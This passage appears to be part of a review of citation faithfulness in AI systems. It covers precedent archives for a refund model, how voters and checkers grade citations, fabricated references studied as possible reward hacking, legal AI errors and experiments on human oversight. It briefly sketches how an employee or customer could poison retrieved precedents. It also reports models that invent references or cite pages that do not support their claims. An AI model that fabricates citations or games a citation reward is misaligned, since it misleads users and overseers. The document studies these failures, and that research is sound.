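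A shop could have a model check past decisions before using them as precedents. Yao and colleagues tested this by having a second model decide each retrieved case again from its facts, without access to the stored decision. The refund model then received the new decision in place of the old one.

The researchers built an archive for the invented policies and reversed 25 percent of its recorded decisions. They chose the cases to reverse at random in one version and took the ones the search ranked highest in the other. They measured how far DeepSeek's decisions moved toward the errors, compared with its decisions when the archive was correct. The table shows the results in percentage points.

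| What the refund model saw | Random errors | Errors in top-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stored decisions | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Stored decisions, with an instruction to check them | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Stored decisions, majority of four answers | 17.6 | 43.1 |
| Facts without decisions | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Decisions made again by DeepSeek | −2.0 | 4.9 |
| Decisions made again by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.9 | 9.8 |
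| No precedents | 7.8 | 18.6 |

When the errors were in the top-ranked cases, asking the refund model to check the stored decisions made almost no difference. Taking the majority answer from four attempts didn't help either, because the false records pushed all four in the same direction. Deciding the cases again in separate calls worked much better.

The last row shows that the false records did not cause all of the movement. Removing the precedents also removes the correct records that had influenced the comparison decisions, and that loss alone moved the model's decisions by 18.6 points in the harder test.

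The check also introduced errors. Even when the archive was correct, 22 to 30 percent of decisions differed from those made with the stored records, compared with 15 percent when the researchers ran the same request again. The planned measure of success counted the checking model's mistakes as well as the false records. On that measure, the check reduced the shift by an estimated 31 to 50 percent, short of the 70 percent goal, and the results were too uncertain to rule out no improvement. DeepSeek also had an advantage as a checker, because Yao and colleagues had selected most of the archive's cases by keeping only those that DeepSeek decided as intended.

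A dishonest employee who could edit the archive and knew which requests were coming could also create errors in top-ranked cases by changing a few matching records. A customer might achieve something similar without access to the archive. After getting one undeserved refund, the customer could submit a near-copy of the request, and the search would probably find the earlier approval. Nobody has tested this attack, but recorded decisions had their largest effect on near-copies.

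Mistakes could also spread without any dishonesty. In Aamodt and Plaza's cycle, the system retains each new decision for future use. If a false approval leads to a second one, the system will retrieve two approvals instead of one for the next similar request. The shop could slow this by storing only decisions a person has reviewed, or by recording which precedents influenced each new decision, so that when the supervisor finds a false record, she can correct it and reopen the decisions that relied on it.

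## Citations in search assistants and research agents

The refund shop's supervisor can check a cited precedent against her own archive, whereas a search assistant's user gets links to web pages and can judge the answer without opening any of them. Developers use such judgements, sometimes made by another model, to rank and train models. The judgements test whether a citation supports the answer, or appears to, but unlike SelfCite's removal scores, they don't test whether the model relied on the page.

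### What voters reward

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected votes on a public website for seven weeks in spring 2025. A user typed a question, two unnamed models with web search answered side by side, and the user could vote for the better answer. The site gathered 12,652 votes and 24,069 conversations with 11,650 people in 136 countries.

To find out which features went with winning, Miroyan and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength and predicts votes from the difference:

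probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ), where *s* = strength of A − strength of B + β × (A's lead on the feature)

The lead is on a standardised scale, and the coefficient β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. If models A and B are equally strong and A leads by one unit on a feature with a β of 0.27, A should win 57 percent of the votes instead of 50.

A language model split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims and compared each claim with the page it cited. Voters favoured citations that supported their claims (coefficient 0.29) and irrelevant citations (0.27) almost equally. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect on votes.

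Voters could not have spotted some of the irrelevant citations without reading the cited page, because the page was loosely related to the claim or the claim differed only subtly from the page's content. The results are also correlational. Voters preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations of every kind, so part of the association may reflect length.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar contest for questions about scientific literature and got a different result. Its 20,832 votes came from 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and taken an hour of training. The table compares the coefficients.

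| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

Expertise may explain the difference. A researcher who knows the field may recognise from the author and year that a paper is irrelevant to the claim, while a member of the public would have to open an unfamiliar page to find out. The tasks also differed. Search Arena's users asked about anything, and the models found their own sources. In SciArena, both models received the same 30 passages from papers, and a program removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points, which left fewer superficial differences to influence voters.

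The negative and positive coefficients for irrelevant citations are not strictly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category. The researchers who voted may have penalized mainly the contradicting ones. Nobody has had both groups of voters judge the same answers, which would show how much of the difference is due to the voters.

### More sources but fewer citations

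Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and added 169 from ResearchQA, a separate collection judged by experts with or studying for PhDs. They distinguished the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

diversity = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of an answer's citations that go to a particular source. Four citations to one paper give a diversity of 0, and four citations to four different papers give 2.

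In the SciArena data, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, and the same increase in the number of citations with a 3.5-point lower chance. In ResearchQA, the figures were 11.7 points higher and 6.5 points lower. ResearchQA's experts also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

Hou and colleagues found that researchers prefer fewer citations, while Zhao and colleagues reported a small positive coefficient for the number of citations in largely the same votes. The results probably differ because Hou and colleagues held diversity, length and content constant. When diversity is fixed, an extra citation will often repeat a source the answer has already cited, and voters may have disliked the repetition. Hou and colleagues also left out ties and answers without citations.

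They then asked four open language models to judge the same pairs without access to the sources. In the ResearchQA answers, they damaged one reference list at a time. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles lowered the judges' preference for an answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the links so that titles led to the wrong pages lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, though a reader who clicked a link would notice the error at once.

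### Working links, relevant pages and unsupported claims

Research agents run many searches and write long reports with citations, which leaves readers with far more to check. Suppose an agent writes that a shop accepts returns for 45 days and links to the shop's returns policy. The link may work and the page may be relevant, but the policy could still give a limit of 30 days.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured these three properties separately in *Cited but Not Verified*. They gave 14 models research questions from a set of 130, used a program to extract each claim with its citation, and fetched the cited pages. A language model then judged whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The table shows the percentage of citations that passed each test for five of the models.

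| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

A reader who clicks only a few links would find little difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, although Opus had almost twice the rate of supported claims.

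When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 78.6 to 16.7 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0 to 57.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of links that worked and of cited pages that were relevant stayed above 92 percent throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, in which a model with many sources is more likely to mix up which source contained which fact. Longer searches may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

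Some of the low support rates may come from the method. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding uncited sentences, including any the model had not meant it to cover. Also, when the grader was uncertain, it marked the claim as failed. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the grader's judgements by hand to calibrate it, but a later study from the same group at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers suggests that such graders tend to be too strict.

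### Checkers that reject good citations

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as citation checkers. The study altered about 60 percent of the claims in a long report on 25 topics, from calculus to penguins. One altered claim described a Taylor series, a way of approximating a function, as a finite sum, but the textbook it cited defines the series as infinite. A good checker should find the textbook page relevant but the claim unsupported.

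Six models labelled the 624 pairs of claims and citations, and a person reviewed every label and settled the disagreements. By these labels, 79.3 percent of the cited pages were relevant and 18.4 percent supported the claim.

The checkers rejected about 86 percent of the claims with the subtlest alterations and nearly all of those altered to state the opposite of the truth. Their main error was rejecting good citations. Depending on the checker, they rejected between 18 and 47 percent of the citations that supported their claims. All eight also judged fewer pages relevant than were marked relevant in the human-reviewed labels. The more expensive checkers were not reliably better. GPT-5-mini, one of the cheapest, was the best at judging relevance, and no checker was clearly better than the others at judging support.

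Errors like these can distort an audit considerably. Suppose 70 of 100 citations are good, and a checker rejects 30 percent of the good ones and accepts 5 percent of the bad ones. It accepts 49 good citations and one or two bad ones, so the audit reports a support rate of about 50 percent instead of 70. The true rates in Onweller and colleagues' audit may therefore be higher than the published ones, though nobody has measured by how much.

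In the benchmark, Leung and colleagues left about 40 percent of the claims unaltered, but the labels count only 18.4 percent of the citations as supporting. Either many of the original citations were poor or the labels were strict. The results also come from a single report that the researchers had filled with errors, so the checkers may behave differently on ordinary text.

Search Arena's voters and these checkers err in opposite directions. Using the votes as a reward could teach a model to add irrelevant citations. Leung and colleagues warn that using a strict checker as a reward could teach a model to hedge or to cite too little.

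### References that do not exist

A model without a search tool can also invent a reference. The usual explanation is that it can't recall a real one and writes something plausible. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested another explanation, that training has taught models to fabricate references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure. If raters prefer answers with sources but don't check them, an invented reference scores as well as a real one.

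Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and methods before running any model. Two of the main predictions were that fabrication would rise during post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor (a base model) into an assistant, and that asking for citations would increase fabrication more in post-trained models than in base models. Naboulsi expected the rise during post-training to be steepest for obscure but real publications, whose references a model is unlikely to remember.

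The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concerned well-known publications, a third obscure ones, and a third had no correct reference. Naboulsi tested 12 versions of open models with 8 to 70 billion weights, saved at different stages of training, and later added three more. There were four prompts. The first was neutral, the second asked for at least two citations, and the third asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. The fourth told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation.

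A program looked up each reference in databases of publications and court cases, and a language model with web search checked every reference the program could not confirm. The table shows the estimated percentage of answers with at least one fabricated reference.

| Models | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, original 12 versions | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| Post-trained models, original 12 versions | 34.2 | 73.7 |
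| Base models, all 15 versions | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| Post-trained models, all 15 versions | 35.2 | 74.9 |

Asking for citations roughly doubled the rate of fabricated citations in post-trained models. Asking for a longer answer raised it much less, to about 45 percent in the original set, so length was not the main cause of the increase. Most base models rarely cited anything, so their low rates don't show that they cited accurately. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B was an exception, as it cited often and fabricated more when asked for sources.

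Fabrication rose steeply during post-training but, contrary to the prediction, not more steeply for questions about obscure publications. With the original 12 versions, the study had only a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With 15 versions, the chance was 83 percent, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction to the prediction.

The timing of the rise also weakens the case that reward hacking caused it. Compared with the base model, the odds of fabrication were ten times as high after supervised fine-tuning on example answers and 17 times as high after the later stages, which reward preferred answers. Most of the increase therefore came before the models were trained on preferences. The examples may have taught them to supply references whether or not they knew any.

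Naboulsi found that a careless grader would reward extra citations. A simple preference model, which saw only surface features such as the number and format of citations, chose the post-trained answer over the base model's in 85.8 percent of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 51.6 percent. Search Arena's voters also preferred answers with more citations.

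The study does not establish the cause because Naboulsi never changed the reward during training. A model that follows the instruction to cite sources but cannot look them up would produce the same results. The study also included no closed commercial models. The exact rates are uncertain too. In a check of 150 references, about 78 percent of those the system called fabricated were fabricated, and it caught about 78 percent of all the fabricated ones. Naboulsi labelled the references alone.

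### Legal research tools

In law, a cited case is a precedent in the original sense. A lawyer can usually confirm within minutes that the case exists, but its existence does not make it authority for the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging whether the cited authority licenses the claim, given the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings. For example, a real decision from another state may support a sentence word for word without being authority for it.

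A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the AI tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big legal databases, can cite cases that don't support their answers. For example, a tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence might answer that the courts are split and cite a case as allowing it under certain conditions, but the lawyer reads the case and finds nothing to that effect.

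Measured error rates for commercial tools are scarce. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a 2025 audit by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools with retrieval gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent of questions. Some vendors had advertised these tools as free of hallucinations. The figures may not describe current versions.

Court records are more recent but don't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI without such errors. According to Demir, a public database listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 19, 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the 2,203 matters, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support. In October 2026, a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming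 them.

One cause may be that the model cites the nearest case when a search finds no suitable one. Demir tested this with general models rather than legal research tools. Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, but omitted the description of that case's holding (what the court decided). The model had to choose the missing holding from five candidates or answer "none of these". In 1,670 questions, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the right answer.

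Six language models chose a wrong holding on 38 to 86 percent of those questions. Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so they might do better with more reasoning. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose a wrong holding on 30 percent, but it also answered "none" to 26 percent of the questions that did have a correct holding. A refund model may likewise cite the closest case because the search returned it, even when its archive contains no applicable precedent.

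Requiring two models to agree reduced the errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone cited a wrong holding in 18.4 percent of all questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if a second, much cheaper model chose the same one, the rate fell to 9.4 percent, but the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. At that error rate, a lawyer would still have to read the cases the system approved.

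## Experiments on whether cited examples help people catch errors

A cited case can help an overseer catch an AI's mistake, but the overseer may still miss it, or the case may make the wrong answer more convincing. To test this, researchers show people right and wrong AI answers, with or without examples or links, and record which answers they accept.

How often people reject wrong answers is a more useful measure than their overall accuracy. Suppose the refund shop's supervisor reviews 100 decisions, 90 of which are right. If the cited precedents persuade her to accept every decision, she will be right 90 percent of the time but catch none of the errors.

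### Training images beside a wrong label

Some of the first experiments used handwritten digits. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two of them, in which 349 people judged a classifier's decisions. The examples were training images that a twin-system looked up according to what the network had learned. People who saw examples rated the classifier's mistakes as more correct. In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (2021), Kenny, Ford and colleagues report a series of such studies in which examples changed only how people perceived errors.

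These ratings are hard to interpret. Someone who sees that a badly written 4 resembles several 9s in the training set may understand why the network chose 9 and still know it was wrong. Or they may become more willing to let the error pass. Only the first effect would help an overseer.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, measured users' decisions instead. They showed 320 lay users a photograph with a classifier's label and confidence score, and asked whether the label was right. Some users also saw a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most to the classifier. Others saw the three training images closest to the photograph, all from the class the classifier had chosen. About half the users judged ImageNet photographs, which cover 1,000 kinds of animals and objects, and the rest judged dog breeds. The table shows the percentage of labels they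 judged correctly.

| Shown with the photograph and label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Score and three nearest training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |
| Score and heatmap (GradCAM) | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Score and heatmap (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.9 | 56.7 |

The loss on dog breeds was statistically significant. On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues report a significant advantage for the training images over GradCAM, but they don't report a test against confidence scores alone. Every user, including those in the comparison group, saw three random training images of the predicted class before each question. The experiment therefore measures what the nearest images add to random ones, which may be less than the full benefit of seeing examples.

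The dog result depends on which photographs were in the test. The classifier mislabeled two thirds of them, and half of its errors came from adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make it mislabel them. On unaltered dog photographs, weighted to match how often easy and hard cases occur in practice, users shown training images scored highest, at 82.9 percent. Every other group of users scored lower than the classifier alone, which reached 81.1 percent when it rejected its own low-confidence labels. The harm came from the adversarial images, where examples made users more likely to accept the wrong breed.

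On ImageNet, a user can often see that the examples don't match the image being classified. When the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the training images showed birds with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. But a mountain dog and a Gordon setter look so alike that most people can't use the examples to tell them apart. All three examples also came from the predicted class, so users never saw examples of the correct breed for comparison.

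*PCNN* shows neighbours from several of the classifier's most probable classes. In its human study, this reduced overreliance and made people more accurate than showing them neighbours from the top class alone did. The shop could similarly print the nearest refusals as well as the nearest approvals.

Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The six who saw training images averaged 76.7 percent, and the five who saw heatmaps averaged 68.0 percent. The groups were small and no group worked without an explanation, so this doesn't show whether examples help experts.

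### Similar cases with their true answers

A past case can also show people how well the model did on it. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that included this information. The 26 participants explained their thinking aloud on a video call as they worked. Half judged from a short profile whether someone in the United States earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half judged a person's profession from an online biography.

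Each participant first decided 16 cases alone, then decided the same cases again with a model's prediction. For eight of the cases, the display highlighted the features or words that had most influenced the prediction. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar training cases, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. The model was right in 10 of the 16 cases. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

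| Condition | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1 | 60.0 |
| Prediction with highlighted features | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| Prediction with two similar cases | 71.1 | 71.2 |
| Model alone | 62.5 | 62.5 |

When people saw similar cases, they did better than they or the model did alone. Copying the true answers of those cases would not have been enough to do this, since it gave the right answer only 60 to 63 percent of the time across the model's data.

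The gain came mainly from cases where the model was right. When the model was wrong, people shown similar cases gave the right answer 44 percent of the time, down from 49 percent when they had worked alone, according to the published counts for the two tasks together. The accuracy of people shown highlighted features fell from 40 to 21 percent. The similar cases therefore kept the model's errors from misleading people much, but didn't help them avoid more errors than they had alone.

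The same counts suggest what protected them. The next table covers only the decisions where the model was wrong about the new case.

| Model's record on the two similar cases | People gave the right answer |
|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 20 of 23 times |
| Wrong on one | 5 of 22 times |
| Right on both | 9 of 33 times |

In this sample, the model was never wrong on both similar cases when it was right about the new one, so errors on both were a reliable warning that it was wrong about the new case too. Without that warning, people usually accepted the model's wrong answer. To give the supervisor the same warning, the shop would have to show her what its model would have decided in each past case, next to what a person had decided.

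Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. The gain over working alone was significant for professions but only marginally significant for income. Most participants had worked with machine learning. Nobody saw the model's prediction without an explanation, so some of the gain may have come from the model's advice. However, people who saw highlighted features got the same kind of advice and gained little or nothing.

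### Similar cases without labels

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) included the missing comparison in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. They randomly assigned 274 people to four groups and asked them to name the bird in each of 12 photographs, using a reference picture of every species. After answering, each person saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI identified 7 of the 12 birds correctly.

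One group saw only the model's suggestion. The second also saw highlighted pixels, the third saw the two most similar training photographs, and the fourth saw those photographs with highlighting. The photographs had no labels, because Casolin and colleagues wanted every type of explanation to carry about the same information.

| Group | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Changed a wrong answer to match right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
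|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 59.7 | 66.9 | 41.1 | 88.8 |
| Highlighted pixels | 61.4 | 65.5 | 33.1 | 83.7 |
| Similar photographs | 58.1 | 65.4 | 49.0 | 79.3 |
| Similar photographs with highlighting | 57.8 | 63.4 | 50.4 | 72.7 |

Similar photographs raised accuracy by 7.3 points, and the suggestion alone raised it by 7.2. But the last column shows that people who saw similar photographs gave up more of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. When the two groups that saw photographs were combined, the difference from the suggestion-only group was significant, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 25 points. These groups also seemed readier to accept good advice, although this difference was clear only in comparison with the highlighted-pixel group.

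In a second test, people had to guess the AI's suggestion from the explanation alone. When the suggestion was wrong and both photographs showed the suggested species, those who saw photographs did 33.6 points better than those who saw only highlighted pixels. The photographs helped people work out what the AI had concluded, but in the first test they hadn't helped people judge whether it was right.

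### Typical examples instead of close ones

The closest training image isn't always the most helpful one. Ford and Keane (2022) tested 96 people to see how knowledge of a subject affects their understanding of examples. They later cited the study as evidence that people without such knowledge often misread a model's predictions and miss subtle differences between classes.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tried to help such people by choosing different examples. They recruited 98 English speakers to judge a classifier of digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Each person saw 36 digits, half of them misclassified, with three training images of the digit the classifier had chosen. One group saw the nearest images. The other saw images selected by a new method:

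1. For each digit, the method finds the parts of the image that matter most to the classifier.
2. It builds a typical image of the digit by taking the median value of every pixel across the training images.
3. It selects the training images that differ least from this typical image in the parts that matter.

The typical images helped people notice errors. On a scale from 1 to 5 for correctness, people who saw typical images rated the classifier's mistakes 2.49, compared with 2.83 in the group that saw the nearest images. The two groups gave correct classifications almost the same rating (4.33 and 4.35). People with typical images also judged more classifications accurately (70 percent against 65) and spent less time on each (12.9 seconds against 15.7).

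A nearest neighbour of a misread digit tends to share whatever confused the classifier, so it can make the mistake look reasonable. A typical example of the predicted digit makes the mismatch easier to see. But people rated both kinds of example about equally helpful and trusted the system about equally, so asking their opinions would not have revealed the difference. The study had no group without examples, so it can't show whether either kind is better than none.

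The more useful examples were also less connected to the decision under review. They were farther from the new image than the nearest neighbours were, and the formula that ranks them doesn't include the new image. They show what the predicted digit usually looks like, so Ford and Keane improved error detection without making the citation more faithful.

### Links that people rarely open

Language models cite web pages more often than training examples, and a reader has to open a page to check it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested such links with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", an invented AI assistant whose answers the researchers had prepared. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither.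 The table shows the percentage of questions that people answered correctly.

| Theta's response | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 21.8 |
| With explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 |
| With links | 73.4 | 31.8 |
| With explanation and links | 79.9 | 23.1 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Only links helped in both cases, raising accuracy by 6.2 points when Theta was right and by 10.0 points when it was wrong. People still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers that came with links and no explanation. Links also made people more confident. When the answer was wrong and had no explanation, adding links raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

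Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. Participants opened a link about a quarter of the time when they had any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't open any. These figures don't isolate the effect of opening links, because participants chose when to open them, and more careful people may open them more often.

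The experiment also tested links under favourable conditions. Kim and colleagues took them from Perplexity, a separate search assistant, and found that the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong. For example, Theta might state that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but a reader could catch the error by reading the linked population statistics. A model that picks sources to suit its answer might link to a page with the same mistake, which could make a reader who opened it more certain of the wrong answer.

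*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) studied first impressions on a much larger scale. Each of 5,151 people saw a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was right or wrong. Depending on the group, the screenshot showed source icons, a confidence rating, source icons with a sentence about how well the sources agreed, or none of these.

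The indicators had little effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers with source icons at 3.79 and those with a confidence percentage at 3.66. No difference between groups was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Across all groups, correct answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. One of the wrong answers advised watering a snake plant every day. Labelling an answer as high rather than low confidence raised its rating by 0.15, and this increase did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

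Participants saw only a screenshot and couldn't open the sources, so the experiment shows how the presence of sources affects people's impressions, not whether reading the sources helps. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and about 95 percent said they checked answers at least occasionally. People may check less than they report, or may have had less reason to check Theta's trivia than answers that affect them. One of the eight people Warren's team interviewed said she would probably not check sources when in a rush. Several wanted the relevant excerpt beside the claim so they wouldn't have to search a whole page.

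### Why the results conflict

One possible reason the results conflict is that only some experiments showed people the true labels. The two studies that used a pair of similar cases fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues showed the true answers and the model's past mistakes, and people resisted wrong predictions about as well as they had alone. Casolin and colleagues showed neither, and people resisted wrong suggestions less often. But true labels can't be the whole explanation, because users in the ImageNet test had the highest accuracy when they saw training images, which revealed no past mistakes.

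The ImageNet result fits better with a second explanation, that examples help only when people can judge whether they resemble the new case. People could do this for a lorikeet and a bee-eater, but often couldn't for two breeds of dog. The Kannada study also supports this explanation, since typical examples made the comparison easier for people who couldn't read the script.

Knowing the subject doesn't always protect people from being misled. In the bird study, the differences between types of explanation appeared only among people who were good at the task, perhaps because they had more correct answers to lose. Casolin and colleagues also describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which bird experts were more easily misled than others when the AI was wrong but the examples matched its suggestion. An expert may recognise that the examples show the suggested species and take this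 as a sign that the suggestion is right.

The effort of checking may also matter. Casolin and colleagues summarise five studies in which Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce overreliance when they are easy to understand, and that people use them more when a correct answer earns a larger reward. On this view, people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of accepting a wrong answer. Theta's links required considerable effort. People spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they had links but opened none.

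Effort could also explain some of the difference between the two studies that used pairs of similar cases. Chen and colleagues paid participants $35 for a session of about 45 minutes, and a moderator prompted those who stopped explaining their thinking, conditions that encourage careful comparison. A third of the participants in the bird study were online workers who received $1.20 plus 5 cents for each correct answer, and most of the others were students earning course credit. The two studies differed in both labels and effort, so comparing them can't show which mattered more. Repeating the bird study with labelled photographs would help separate the two effects.

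In the dog and bird tests, people who saw example photographs accepted more wrong answers than people who didn't. Effort doesn't explain this, because the photographs were already on the screen, and people who ignored them should have done about as well as those who never saw them. The examples must have made the wrong answers more convincing.

For the shop, these results favour showing the supervisor a few past requests, some supporting approval and some supporting refusal, with the correct outcome and the model's own decision for each. No experiment described here tested that combination, and none used refund requests. Listing only similar approvals under a proposed approval is closer to the displays that misled people in the dog and bird experiments.

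### Examples the model may not have used

None of these experiments showed that the model had relied on the example it displayed. In the dog and bird studies, the classifier decided first, and a program then looked for training images with similar internal representations. Chen and colleagues compared profiles and biographies by their features, and Theta's links came from a different system. None of the experiments used a prototype network, which would at least have supplied examples that enter its own calculation.

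Users may assume that citations are more closely connected to an answer than they are. One person whom Warren and colleagues interviewed took a link as a sign that the AI had done research to produce its answer. That inference would be wrong for Theta and for any other system that adds citations after producing its answer.

Morrison and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing whether faithfulness matters, because it varied the correctness of the explanations. Examples that disagreed with the AI's suggestion were especially deceptive, and people may have used agreement to decide quickly whether to trust the AI. But an example can agree with a suggestion without having influenced it, so the experiment did not test the AI's reliance on the examples.

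A direct test could show the same wrong decisions to three groups of people. One group would also see cases that the model had relied on, according to removal tests. Another would see cases that merely looked similar, and the third would see no cases. It isn't obvious which group would catch the most errors, because a faithful citation can reveal a bad reason for a decision, such as applying the laptop policy to headphones, but it can also look irrelevant to the person checking it.

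Interviews suggest that people who might use influence scores at work have hardly encountered them. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who built or used AI systems in fields such as healthcare and human resources. None knew of methods that trace a model's output to its training data. A doctor was interested in seeing similar training cases to decide how far to trust a prediction, but called looking into training data a luxury that takes time. The developers were more interested, because much of their work was finding faulty data.

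In a follow-up survey by the same group, *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) asked 31 developers to investigate errors by a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model in a mock-up of a debugging tool. The developers could choose whether the tool measured a training example's relevance by removing the example, changing its label or giving it more weight. They showed no clear preference among these, although most research on influence functions concerns removal. They preferred to see ten training examples, the most the tool allowed, rather than one. Like the preference votes on search assistants, the survey recorded what people wanted to see but did not measure whether ten examples helped them find the cause of an error.
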